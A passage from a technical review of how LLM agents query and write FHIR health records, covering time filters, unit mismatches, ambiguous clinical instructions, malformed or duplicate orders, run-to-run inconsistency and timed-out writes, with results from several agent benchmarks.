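Some servers can supply the reference time. Oracle's *FHIR Search extensions* describes a server that accepts `%now` and `%today` as date values, so an agent that uses them can't get the current time wrong. But the page wrongly describes `date=le%now` as a search for dates "later than now". `le` matches dates up to now, and an agent that learned the syntax from this page could copy the mistake. The server's clock also doesn't help with MedAgentBench's old records.

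A server may also ignore a time filter. HL7 doesn't require servers to support most search parameters, and it advises them to ignore any they don't recognize. If the agent misspells `date`, the reply may contain results of every age and still look normal. The agent can check the reply's "self" link, which shows the parameters the server used. It can also send `Prefer: handling=strict`, which asks the server to return an error rather than ignore a parameter. Some servers disregard this setting, but checking the dates of the returned results works on any server.

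### Time taken and time resulted

According to HL7's *Resource Observation*, a blood test result has an effective time, when staff collected the sample, and an issued time, when it became available to clinicians. The standard `date` search uses only the effective time.

In the invented example, suppose the laboratory released the 2.0 result at 06:00 but had to rerun the earlier sample and released its result, 1.7, at 07:00. An agent that goes by issued time would report 1.7 as the latest value. For a treatment decision, the effective time is better because it shows when the patient's blood had that level. The issued time is more useful for a question such as which results have come back since the morning round.

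The newest entry may also have no value yet. If a nurse drew blood at 09:30 and the laboratory is still working on it, the record may contain an Observation with the status "registered" and no value. A cancelled test can leave a similar entry. An agent that requests only the newest entry might conclude that the patient has no magnesium result. It is better to request the latest few entries and take the newest one with a valid status and a value.

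HL7's *Operation-observation-lastn* defines `$lastn`, a search in which the server sorts the results and returns the latest for each code. If two results have the same effective time, `$lastn` returns both, whereas a search with `_count=1` returns only one. But `$lastn` also returns results that staff have marked as entered in error, unless the agent filters by status.

When researchers test agents on old records, the agent can also see values that no clinician could have known at the time. For example, a sample taken at 09:30 passes a filter for dates up to 10:15 even if the laboratory didn't release the result until 11:00. *EHR2Trace* (2026) measured how much information from the future can distort results, using models that predict patient outcomes from the records of 131,007 patients. The models were scored by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is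 chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Six hours after admission, a model limited to information available by then scored 0.829, while a model trained and tested with backdated diagnoses scored 0.965. The model trained on backdated diagnoses scored only 0.642 when it was given just the information available at the time.

These were prediction models, not agents, and late diagnoses probably leak more information than a late magnesium value would. Still, it makes sense for a test on old records to hide everything issued after the reference time. FHIR has no standard search by issued time, so the harness has to filter the results after retrieving them.

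A pharmacy may dispense a drug that the patient never receives, so *EHR2Trace* keeps dispensing records separate from administration records. An agent that has to find the time of the last dose needs the administration record.

### Units, limits and values that aren't there

An agent can mistake a normal result for an alarming one if it compares the result with a limit in different units. A normal magnesium level of 2.0 mg/dL is about 0.82 mmol/L. If a laboratory reports in mmol/L and the agent compares 0.82 with a limit of 1.7 mg/dL, the patient appears severely deficient.

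A FHIR search can include the unit, as in `value-quantity=lt1.7||mg/dL`, but HL7 makes unit conversion optional for servers. A server that doesn't convert may leave out every result in mmol/L. It is safer to fetch the results without a value filter and have software convert the units before comparing the values.

The agent also needs a threshold for "low". *ART*'s magnesium task, described earlier, has a lower limit of 1.7 mg/dL. Chen and colleagues gave their agent instructions with an example that defines low magnesium as below 1.5 mg/dL. A patient with a level of 1.6 would get magnesium under the first threshold but not the second. A value exactly at the limit is normal if the limit comes from the result's own reference range, because HL7 includes the endpoints in that range.

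Some results give only a limit. If a level is too low to measure, the Observation stores the limit as a number and a "<" sign in a separate field. An agent that reads only the number treats "below 2.0" as exactly 2.0, which makes any average that includes it too high.

Filters also drop records that lack the field in question. HL7 gives the example of a search for allergies with the status "active", which leaves out every allergy with no status. HL7 calls this "probably unsafe" and recommends a second search for allergies whose status is missing. Similarly, an SQL filter on `taken_at` drops rows with no date. Without the filter, PostgreSQL puts those rows first when it sorts from newest to oldest, so a query for the latest result can return an undated one.

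### How often agents make these errors

*ART*, released in January 2026, has the most direct evidence on these steps. Its researchers compared agents' MedAgentBench outputs with the correct answers and found three main classes of failure:

- **Retrieval.** Agents reported that there was no recent potassium level when there was one, or picked an older value because they hadn't sorted the results.
- **Aggregation.** They calculated a wrong 24-hour average, often from the right records.
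- **Threshold judgement.** They misjudged whether a value was low enough to require an order.

The researchers then built 200 new tasks for each class, using 50,000 observations from 695 patients. For retrieval, they chose patients with three or fewer measurements, several readings within two hours, or a reading 23 to 25 hours old. The aggregation tasks used 24-hour windows with at least three glucose, potassium or sodium results. For threshold judgement, they sampled values from seven ranges between critically low and critically high, including borderline ones. Some of the limits depended on the patient's age or sex. A language model varied the wording of the instructions, and clinicians reviewed a sample of the tasks.

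| Class | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, original prompt | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| Retrieval, prompt that says to sort by date | 100% | 100% |
| Aggregation | 28% | 64% |
| Threshold judgement | 32% | 38% |

The retrieval result is the most useful. Adding one instruction to sort by date removed every retrieval failure in both models, so they could evidently sort but didn't unless told to. A search tool that sorts by date by default would have the same effect without relying on the prompt.

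The other two results are harder to interpret. Both models date from 2024, and *ART* calls its success rates "projected", so it isn't entirely clear how the researchers obtained them. The agents ran in MedAgentBench's framework, which has no calculator, so some of the aggregation failures may be arithmetic errors. *ART* doesn't separate these from failures caused by wrong time windows or missing data.

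Some instructions ask for replacement if a value is "clinically low" without giving a number, so the threshold scores probably combine two kinds of failure. An agent may misapply a limit it knows, or it may choose a reasonable limit that differs from the benchmark's. One of *ART*'s examples also appears to contain a mistake. It describes nine potassium cases with "borderline" values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL, but laboratories normally report potassium in mmol/L or mEq/L, and 2.0 in those units is dangerously low. The numbers and the unit would fit magnesium, although a magnesium of 2.0 mg/dL is normal.

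*ART* also grades only the final answer, and it acknowledges that an agent can use the wrong time filter and still happen to return the right value, as in the invented example.

### What a calculator fixes

Chen and colleagues gave their agent a calculator that evaluates Python expressions, including dates, and told it to use the tool for all arithmetic. They credit the calculator with a large improvement on the task that requires averaging a patient's readings. But they also rewrote the prompt and the other tools, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the calculator.

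A calculator removes errors in adding, dividing and counting days, but it doesn't check whether the agent has chosen the right inputs. With the date-only filter in the invented example, it would correctly average the wrong three numbers and return 1.70.

Agents also make mistakes when they turn a dosing rule into a formula. In the potassium task, a level of 3.2 is three steps of 0.1 below the threshold and requires 30 mEq. Python stores 3.2 only approximately, so `3.5 - 3.2` gives 0.2999999999999998. A formula that rounds down to whole steps then gives two steps and a dose of 20 mEq. The calculator that Chen and colleagues built includes a library for exact decimals, but the agent has to use it.

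Some agents don't use the tools they have. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) tested 23 models on 118 medical calculation tasks and found a "marked reluctance" to use external tools for numerical work. Even Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best performers, had substantial gaps, such as difficulty choosing the right calculator for a vague request.

The server or the harness can do common calculations in full. HL7 describes a `$stats` operation that returns the average, minimum, maximum and count of a patient's measurements over a period. The count is a useful check. In the invented example, a count of three would show that the 1.4 had been included by mistake.

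### How far a condition reaches

An agent can have the right value and the right threshold and still misread the condition. In the potassium task, the sentence after the one about replacing low potassium begins "Also pair this order with a morning serum potassium level". The agent built by Chen and colleagues misread this instruction and included the morning test in its plan "regardless of whether the potassium is low or not."

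Let $L$ mean that the potassium is low, $R$ that the agent orders the replacement, and $T$ that it orders the test. The benchmark expects

$$L \rightarrow (R \wedge T),$$

but the agent followed

$$(L \rightarrow R) \wedge T.$$

If the patient's potassium is low, both formulas lead to the same two orders. The orders differ only when potassium is normal, so a test set with only low-potassium patients would not reveal the error. The error causes little harm here, only an unnecessary blood test. Chen and colleagues also describe a more serious version, in which earlier runs ordered the potassium itself whatever the patient's level.

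*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test, written with programming tasks in mind, for whether the agent or the instruction is at fault in such cases. Five competent people in the field are given the instruction but not shown how the answers will be graded. If most of them would produce answers that the grader rejects, the task is at fault.

Nobody seems to have tested clinicians on the potassium instruction, but most would probably read it correctly. "This order" refers to the replacement order, and if the potassium is normal, there is no replacement order to pair a test with. The agent misread the instruction, though the mistake is understandable because the sentence starts with "Also" and doesn't repeat the condition.

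Chen and colleagues' prompt told the agent to restate each instruction before acting and to identify its conditions. The agent did so in this run, and the words "regardless of whether" come from its restatement. Restating the condition didn't prevent the misreading, but it made the mistake visible before the agent ordered anything, which gives a reviewer or a second model a chance to catch it.

The published prompt also has a rule for instructions of the form "If X, then do Y, and also do Z". The agent should treat both Y and Z as conditional "unless Z is clearly independent," which it has to judge for itself. Rewriting the instruction is more reliable: "If potassium is below 3.5, order the replacement and a repeat test for 8 am tomorrow. Otherwise, order neither."

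### When the instruction doesn't cover the case

The HbA1c task is ambiguous for some patients. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. The agent has to report the patient's last value and order a new test if that value is more than a year old. The instruction doesn't say whether to order a test when the patient has no HbA1c result at all. In the runs that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent correctly answered -1 for these patients, but it was inconsistent about ordering a test.

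Both choices are defensible, and clinicians could easily disagree about which is right. If the aim is for every patient to have a result from the past year, a patient with no result at all needs the test most. But the instruction sets a condition on the age of a result, and a patient with no result doesn't meet it.

The form of the query can settle the question without anyone noticing. Here are two ways to find patients who need a new test:

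```sql
-- A: the latest result is more than a year old
SELECT patient_id
FROM lab_results
WHERE test_code = 'A1C'
GROUP BY patient_id
HAVING MAX(taken_at) < '2022-11-13 10:15';

-- B: there is no result from the past year
SELECT p.patient_id
FROM patients AS p
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM lab_results AS r
  WHERE r.patient_id = p.patient_id
    AND r.test_code = 'A1C'
    AND r.taken_at >= '2022-11-13 10:15'
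);
```

The two queries differ only for patients with no dated result, whom query A leaves out and query B includes. An agent that writes either query has made a policy decision about whether to include these patients, probably without mentioning it.

The remedy is an explicit rule for missing data. In the benchmark, the correct response to a missing HbA1c is to order a new test. After a failure, Chen and colleagues' agent wrote itself a note to treat a missing HbA1c as more than a year old, answer -1 and place the order. With its notes in the prompt, it got every remaining task in both the potassium and HbA1c families right. The agent learned this benchmark's convention rather than how to reason better about HbA1c, and another hospital might require the opposite. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that physicians oversee such notes and that hospitals record which correction each one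 came from.

When the researchers reran the potassium task with only the HbA1c note added, the agent unexpectedly stopped ordering the morning test for patients with normal potassium. They suggest it had learned something general about how users phrase instructions. That is possible, but the evidence comes from one note and one model, and the extra text may simply have drawn the agent's attention to conditions in the instructions.

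Missing data can also mean that a request rests on a false assumption. In a case from *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), an agent was asked for the earliest potassium value from a patient's first hospitalization, which the request said included a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The diagnosis was actually from the second stay. The agent noticed the mismatch but answered with 4.3 mEq/L from the second stay, when the correct response was that no value met the request. A clinician might find that answer helpful because the agent named the stay it came from, but software that passes only the number to the next step would lose that warning. This fits the finding by Chatrath and colleagues that agents give definite answers too often when evidence is missing.

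Even careful protocols have gaps. Chen and colleagues wrote new tasks that they consider less ambiguous than the originals. One includes a protocol for TSH, a hormone that rises when the thyroid is underactive, and free T4, a thyroid hormone. Listing the possible cases shows which ones the protocol covers.

| TSH (µIU/mL) | Free T4 | Action in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 twice, at least a month apart | Any | Start levothyroxine, repeat both tests in 6 weeks |
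| Above 10 once | Any | None given |
| 4.5 to 10 | Normal | Repeat both tests in 3 months |
| 4.5 to 10 | Low, high or missing | None given |
| Below 4.5 or missing | Any | None given |

A patient with a single TSH of 12 fits neither rule. Doing nothing follows the protocol literally, but a clinician would probably want at least a repeat test. Before an agent uses a protocol, its writers can draw up a table like this and fill in the cases that no rule covers, including those with missing values.

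The agent needs a way to ask about the cases they overlook. Chen and colleagues' prompt told it not to ask the user any clarifying questions, which is reasonable in an automated benchmark where nobody can answer. On a ward, the same prompt would force the agent to guess whenever an instruction has a gap.

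## Filing an order in a form the server accepts

Once an agent decides that a patient needs 30 mEq of potassium, it has to write an order that the server can process. The server usually rejects an order in the wrong format and returns an error, but it may accept one with the wrong drug or dose. The agent may also finish without sending any order.

### What a valid order contains

Here is a correct POST request for the potassium order described earlier. `[base]` stands for the server's address, and a full payload would also name the coding system.

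```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest

{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S6474456"},
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {"coding": [{"code": "40032-917-01"}]},
  "authoredOn": "2023-11-13",
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "route": {"text": "oral"},
    "doseAndRate": [{"doseQuantity": {"value": 30, "unit": "mEq"}}]
  }]
}
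```

This request is faulty:

```
POST [base]

{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "plan",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S6474456"},
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {"coding": [{"code": "40032-917-01"}]},
  "authoredOn": "2023-11-13",
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "route": {"text": "oral"},
    "doseAndRate": [{"doseQuantity": {"value": 30, "unit": "mg"}}]
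  }]
}
```

The server rejects the faulty request because it goes to the root address instead of the MedicationRequest endpoint. If the agent corrects only the address, the server will probably accept the order with two mistakes still in it. An intent of `plan` means someone intends to give the drug, but it doesn't authorize anyone to do so. The unit is also wrong, since 30 mg of potassium is less than 1 mEq.

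The agent can't fix the intent by editing the record. Under HL7's draft guide *Clinical Order Workflows*, turning a plan into an order requires a new request that refers back to the plan.

HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest* requires a FHIR drug order to include only the status, intent, drug and patient, so an order for potassium with no dose is valid. The NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource* recommends that a basic working system also require the dosage instruction, the date and the person making the request. A hospital can enforce such rules on its own server.

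If the server creates the order, it replies `201 Created` and gives the new record's address. HL7 assigns `400` to a request that the server can't parse or that breaks basic FHIR rules, `404` to an unsupported resource type or an address that isn't a FHIR endpoint, and `422` to an order that breaks the server's own rules. Addresses are case-sensitive, so `medicationrequest` may fail where `MedicationRequest` works. HL7 doesn't expect servers to separate `400` from `422` strictly, so the agent should read the error text as well as the status code.

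| Failure | Example | Server's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed request | A missing bracket or no status | 400 | No order |
| Wrong endpoint | A correct payload sent to the root address | 400 or 404 | No order |
| Wrong clinical content | 30 mg instead of 30 mEq | 201 | A wrong order in the record |
| Order never sent | The agent finishes after reading the potassium level | None | No order |

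An agent can read an error message and try again, but it gets no error for a wrong dose or an order it never sent. Someone can find these mistakes only by comparing the orders with the instruction.

### Running the same task five times

An agent may make one of these errors in one run and a different one in the next. *Same Patient, Different Order*, released in September 2026, measures this variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave agents the same task five times with identical inputs, which they call a same-input rerun, and compared the orders the agents sent.

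The experiment used 50 MedAgentBench tasks, the first ten from each of the five families that can involve writing data. The models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about four and eight billion parameters. Each model ran every task five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At 0.05 it nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 0.7 its choices vary more.

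The researchers also checked whether their hardware added variation. With randomness turned off by setting the temperature to zero, 20 identical prompts always produced 20 identical replies when the computer handled one request at a time. When it handled several at once, as a hospital's server would, the wording varied in 4 of 12 test conditions. A temperature of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave the same way twice.

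Under the researchers' main rule, two runs agree only if they sent the same set of orders, and two orders are the same only if their endpoints and entire payloads match. Even "Orthopaedic" in one run and "Orthopedic" in another counts as a difference. A run that ordered nothing has an empty set. A looser comparison uses only clinical content, such as codes, recorded values, doses and routes, and ignores timestamps, status and labels.

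The study has six measures, each applied to a group, meaning the five runs of one task. The four measures about orders leave out groups in which no run sent an order.

| Measure | A group counts if | 4B, 0.05 | 4B, 0.7 | 8B, 0.05 | 8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-set divergence | The runs sent different sets of orders | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 21 | 43 of 43 |
| Omission split | Some runs sent an order and others sent none | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 26 of 43 |
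| Endpoint divergence | Orders went to different addresses | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 12 of 43 |
| Clinical-content divergence | A code, value, drug, dose or route changed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 28 of 43 |
| Trajectory divergence | The runs took different steps | 28 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Verdict instability | Some runs passed and others failed | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

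These counts depend on the number of reruns. Suppose an agent forgets an order one time in ten. Five runs would then include both sent and missing orders 41% of the time, and ten runs would do so 65% of the time. To allow comparison with other studies, the researchers also report the share of pairs of runs in a group that disagree:

$$d = \frac{1}{\binom{5}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[O_i \neq O_j]$$

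Here $O_i$ is the set of orders from run $i$, and the bracketed term is 1 if two sets differ and 0 if they match. The forgetful agent would average 0.18 no matter how many times it ran. In the study, raising the temperature increased the average from 0.08 to 0.29 for the 4B model and from 0.33 to 0.78 for the 8B model.

### What changed between runs

With the 8B model at temperature 0.7, the orders differed in all 43 groups that sent any. The clinical content differed in 28 of them. The code for what the agent was ordering or recording differed in 23 groups, a recorded value in 18, the drug in 5 and the dose in 3, and some groups differed in more than one of these. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run filed "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, another filed 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third filed 77 under the diastolic code.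 In another task, one run ordered a gram of magnesium and another posted an Observation instead.

In 26 groups, the agent sent an order in some runs but not in others. Of the 72 runs without an order in these groups, 61 ended with the agent declaring itself finished, 7 ended on a malformed action, and only 4 ended because the agent ran out of rounds.

Not all of these runs were mistakes, because some tasks call for no order. Ghafouri reports that only three of MedAgentBench's 300 tasks require a drug order. The 8B model sent something in 15 of the 20 magnesium and potassium groups, so in at least 12 of those 15, ordering nothing was correct and the runs that sent an order were wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate missing orders from unnecessary ones.

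The benchmark's score often didn't reflect the changes. In 22 of the 43 groups, the agent sent different orders across the five runs, but all five failed. A developer who saw only the five failures wouldn't know whether to fix an address, a code or a missing order.

The study provides less evidence about agents that succeed. No group passed all five runs while changing what it ordered, though two groups that passed every run varied only the label beside the procedure code. The researchers showed that weak agents fail inconsistently, and they say that testing whether agents also succeed inconsistently would require a stronger set of models.

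The rates don't describe frontier agents. Both models are small, and the researchers quantised them to four bits, storing their numbers at low precision to fit them on a consumer graphics card. To test the effect of quantisation, they reran the 4B model at eight bits and temperature 0.7. Orders then differed in 12 of 22 groups, about the same share as before. Endpoint divergence disappeared, but omission splits rose from 4 groups to 12. Precision seems to have affected the kind of errors more than whether they occurred.

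Larger models also vary between runs, although nobody has compared their clinical orders in this way. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks set by Liu and colleagues in a single attempt, but only 28% three times out of three.

### Sending the orders to a real server

MedAgentBench saves no orders, so it doesn't test whether the server would accept them. It reports success for any payload in readable JSON, the text format used in the examples above, whatever address the agent used. To test whether the address mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one ServiceRequest to the benchmark's own server in two ways.

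The server returned `201 Created` and stored the order when it was sent to the ServiceRequest endpoint, but returned `400 Bad Request` and stored nothing when it was sent to the root address. An agent that used the root address in the benchmark would therefore have treated the order as placed, although the server would have rejected it.

The server's error message was "Failed to parse request body as JSON resource", although only the address was wrong. An agent that took the message literally might rewrite a correct payload and send it to the same wrong address.

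Agents can also fail to place an order because they repeat a mistake when they retry. In three referral tasks, the 4B model placed the referral in four of its five runs. In the remaining run, it sent a malformed payload, then made the same mistake when it tried again.

### What typed tools fix

Most of these formatting errors are avoidable, since they arose because the agents in the study had to write the HTTP requests themselves. With a typed tool, the agent only fills in arguments such as patient, drug and dose, and ordinary software builds the request with the right address, resource type and brackets. Chen and colleagues gave their agent such tools because hand-written requests often contained syntax errors.

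With these tools, the redesigned agent completed 266 of 300 new tasks it had not been tuned on. The graders checked fields such as resource type, intent, status and patient reference, so the agent evidently got the format right most of the time. As with the calculator, it isn't clear how much the tools contributed.

A typed tool can still send the wrong patient, code or dose to the correct endpoint, and it doesn't help if the agent never calls it. Liu and colleagues also provided tools that build the requests, yet for each of the twelve models they tested, 14% to 21% of failed checks were failures to carry out an action, often because the agent wrote an order in its note but never filed it. They conclude that the problem is largely independent of a model's ability, but these percentages don't fully support that because they are shares of each model's own failures. A model that fails fewer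 checks can have the same share and still make fewer of these errors, and GPT-5.5 did make fewer than Claude Opus 4.6.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, with typed tools. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments scored 0.69. Agents that varied their tools tended to fail more often, but varying the arguments had no clear effect, and Yagubyan calls that variation benign.

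That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to clinical orders. Many of the differences were in search terms, date formats or the wording of messages, and the grading checked only key arguments. In a clinical order, the argument that differs could be the dose. Agreement on arguments was 0.72 on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on ambiguous ones, so precise instructions may make an agent's orders more consistent.

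Software can also check the arguments before it sends anything. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes rules for MedAgentBench that block a ServiceRequest unless its status is `active` and its intent is `order`. Other rules block a drug order that has no date or no coded drug. These rules would block a test order whose intent is `plan`, but they can't detect a valid code for the wrong test. A hospital could add a list of permitted units for each drug, which would stop the order for 30 mg of potassium.

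### Stopping an order

Agents also need to know how an EHR records that an order has ended. Chen and colleagues asked their agent to find duplicate orders for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and discontinue the older one. The agent didn't recognize that discontinuing an order meant changing its status. An agent used to ordinary databases might try to delete the order instead.

Deleting an order is usually the wrong choice because it removes the record without necessarily stopping the treatment. HL7 advises against inferring anything about the real-world order from a deletion, unless the resource type's documentation gives deletion another meaning. A pharmacy might keep preparing the heparin even though clinicians can no longer find the order in the chart. Some servers also refuse all deletions.

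HL7's *Medicationrequest status* defines several ways in which a drug order can pause or end.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `on-hold` | Treatment has paused and staff expect to resume it |
| `cancelled` | Someone withdrew the order before the patient received any of the drug |
| `stopped` | Treatment ended permanently before the patient had received every dose |
| `completed` | Everything the order called for has happened |
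| `entered-in-error` | The order should not have been in the record |

FHIR R4, the current widely used version of HL7's standard, defines `entered-in-error` vaguely. HL7's draft of a later version gives clearer examples, such as an order for the wrong patient, drug or dose. An order can have this status even if the patient has already taken some of the drug.

Chen and colleagues describe the correct response to the heparin task as issuing a MedicationRequest for the same drug with the status "canceled" or "completed". On a real server this could leave the heparin running, because their agent had a tool to create drug orders but none to update them. A POST always creates a new record, so the old order would stay active beside a new one marked as cancelled. If the patient had already received some heparin, the right status would be `stopped`. The spelling "canceled" is also wrong, because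 FHIR's code is `cancelled`, with two l's.

The agent should change the existing order instead. If the older heparin order has the identifier 847, it can send:

```
PATCH [base]/MedicationRequest/847

[{"op": "replace", "path": "/status", "value": "stopped"}]
```

If the server doesn't support PATCH, the agent can send the complete order with its new status in a PUT request. A PUT replaces the whole record, so any field the agent leaves out, such as the dose, may disappear.

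Test orders follow HL7's general pattern for requests, which uses `revoked` where drug orders use `cancelled` and `stopped`. To withdraw both orders from the potassium task before the patient takes a dose, an agent would set the drug order to `cancelled` and the repeat test to `revoked`.

Changing an order's status may not be enough to cancel it once a pharmacy or laboratory has begun work. HL7's *Cancelling and Modifying Orders*, another draft guide, requires the system that placed the order to also send a Task, a resource that requests an action. The pharmacy or laboratory can then accept or reject the cancellation. The guide allows only the party that created an order to change it directly, so an agent working for a pharmacist would have to ask the prescriber to cancel. IHE, an organization that writes guides for connecting health systems, describes the same arrangement in *Medication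 Prescription and Dispense (MPD)*.

Developers can build most of these rules into a tool for stopping drug orders. The tool could check whether the patient has received any doses, choose between `cancelled` and `stopped`, and send a cancellation request if the pharmacy has begun work. The agent would still have to pick the right order to stop.

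## Avoiding duplicate orders

An agent can duplicate a patient's potassium order in two ways. It may fail to check the record and miss an order that a physician placed an hour earlier, or it may resend its own request after a timeout even though the first request reached the server. Searching the record before writing prevents most duplicates of other people's orders. A search is less reliable after a timeout, because the first order may not appear in the record until after the agent has looked.

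### What makes two orders equivalent

FHIR has no field that marks one order as a duplicate of another, so the agent has to compare orders to find duplicates. In the heparin task described earlier, Chen and colleagues asked their agent to find a patient's duplicate heparin orders and discontinue the older one. Here is an invented list of orders for such a patient on 13 November.

| Order | Text | Ordered | Status |
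|---|---|---|---|
| 841 | Heparin 5,000 units under the skin every 12 hours | 9 November | stopped |
| 844 | Heparin flush to keep an intravenous line open | 10 November | active |
| 847 | Heparin 5,000 units under the skin every 12 hours | 11 November | active |
| 860 | Hep SQ 5000 units BID | 13 November | active |

Orders 847 and 860 are the duplicates, since "SQ" means under the skin and "BID" means twice a day. An agent that searches the active orders for the word "heparin" finds 844 and 847 but misses 860. If it then stops 844, the older of the two, the patient loses the flush and still gets a double dose.

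Comparing codes catches only some duplicates. Some orders have no code, like the ondansetron order that the same agent missed, and two strengths of one drug have different NDC codes. Comparing active ingredients works better, and RxNorm, a US drug vocabulary, links each product to its ingredients. Two orders can be duplicates even if their doses differ. If one physician orders 30 mEq of potassium for a low result and another orders 40 mEq for the same result, the patient needs only one of the orders.

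The agent also has to check when each order applies. Potassium tests at 8 am and 2 pm are separate tests, and a single dose now may be meant to go with a regular order that starts tonight. The agent has to check status and intent as well. A new order can duplicate one that is on hold, but not one that has been stopped. An order that carries out an earlier `plan` isn't a duplicate of that plan.

Some of these comparisons need clinical judgement. An agent that can't tell whether two orders serve the same purpose should show both to a clinician.

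Stopping the older order, 847, could leave the patient with no heparin if a pharmacist notices the same duplicate and stops 860 at the same time. HL7 defines an `If-Match` header that makes the server refuse a change if someone has altered the record since the agent read it. That check covers 847 but not 860, so the agent should search again afterwards and confirm that exactly one of the two orders is still active.

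### Searching before ordering

Before it orders potassium, an agent can fetch every drug order that is in force or on hold:

`GET MedicationRequest?patient=S6474456&status=active,on-hold&_include=MedicationRequest:medication`

The search leaves out the drug code so that it also returns orders with a different code or no code. The agent, or software in the harness, then compares ingredients and timing. For a repeat blood test, it would search ServiceRequests in the same way.

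Some agents can't check for an existing order before placing a new one. Chen and colleagues gave their agent a tool to create ServiceRequests but none to search them. In one of their new tasks, the agent must order the removal of a urinary catheter if it has been in place for more than 48 hours with no documented removal order. If an earlier removal order were stored as a ServiceRequest, as the agent's own would be, the agent couldn't find it and would place a duplicate.

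Search results also go out of date. If the agent searches at 10:15:00 and a physician orders potassium at 10:15:10, the agent's order at 10:15:20 is a duplicate even though the agent searched first. The gap between the search and the order is usually short, but it grows if the agent searches at the start of a long task and orders at the end.

### Letting the server check

HL7 defines a conditional create, in which the server does the search itself just before it creates the order. The agent adds the search as a header:

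```
POST [base]/MedicationRequest
If-None-Exist: patient=S6474456&code=40032-917-01&status=active
```

| Orders that match | What the server does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | Creates the new order | 201 |
| One | Ignores the new order and returns the existing one | 200 |
| Several | Creates nothing | 412 |

An agent can easily misread a 200 reply as a success. If it asked for 30 mEq and the existing order is for 10 mEq, the patient still has an order for 10 mEq. Servers may even reply 201 when they recognize an order as a duplicate. The agent therefore has to read the returned order.

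The server checks only for orders that match the search. The header above would miss a potassium order filed under another product code, and without the code it would match every active drug order the patient has. Conditional create is also still in trial use, and HL7 doesn't expect every server to support it. Google Cloud's Healthcare API, which hosts FHIR records, limits it to searches by a record's identifier. On such a server, conditional create can stop the agent from filing its own order twice, but it can't detect a physician's order for the same drug, because that order has a different identifier.

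### When the reply goes missing

A timeout means the agent stopped waiting for a reply. The server may never have received the order, may have created it before the reply was lost, or may still be working on it, and the agent sees the same message in all three cases. This makes the order an ambiguous write, and resending it is right only if the server never carried out the first request and never will.

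*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle writes that time out. Its test environment, LIMBO, simulates six company services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. It has no health records, so the rates may differ in a hospital, but a timed-out drug order leaves an agent with the same problem as a timed-out charge. The agents had jobs such as billing three customers or announcing a release, and each instruction asked for every action to happen exactly once. They could also wait, ask a simulated on-call operator for help, or use their final report to list any operations whose outcome they weren't sure of.

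LIMBO can inject twelve kinds of fault into a chosen write.

| Reply to the agent | What happens to the write | Safe recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Never takes effect | Check, then resend |
| Timeout | Took effect, but the reply was lost | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout | Takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Resend with the same key, or wait |
| Timeout | Takes effect after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Resend with the same key |
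| Error 500 | Never takes effect | Check, then resend |
| Error 500 | Took effect | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout on a batch | Half of the batch took effect | Resend only the missing half |
| Success | Took effect twice | Put a key on the first request |
| Error 503, temporary | No effect | Wait, then resend |
| Error 429, too many requests | No effect | Wait, then resend |
| Error 503, permanent | No effect | Stop and report |
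| Error 400, renamed field | No effect | Correct the request |

An idempotency key is a label that the agent or harness attaches to a write. If the server receives the same key twice, it carries out the write only once and returns the first result again.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models in a simple harness and in three commercial or open-source ones. A program checked each episode against a ledger of every action that had taken effect. Extra actions counted as duplicates even if the agent later undid them, because a customer who gets a refund was still charged twice.

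| Model | Lost reply, misleading error 500 or partial batch | Write still in flight | Write delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
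| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li counts the first six models in the table as frontier models. When a write timed out because only the reply was lost, these models made duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before resending. They made duplicates in 56% of episodes when the write was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered it twice. In the last case, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no sign of a problem, which is why the rates in that column hardly vary between models.

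The choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates for faults that a check can resolve, but only 8% for the other two faults. For those two, 81% came from what the service offered, such as whether it accepted keys. The harness made almost no difference.

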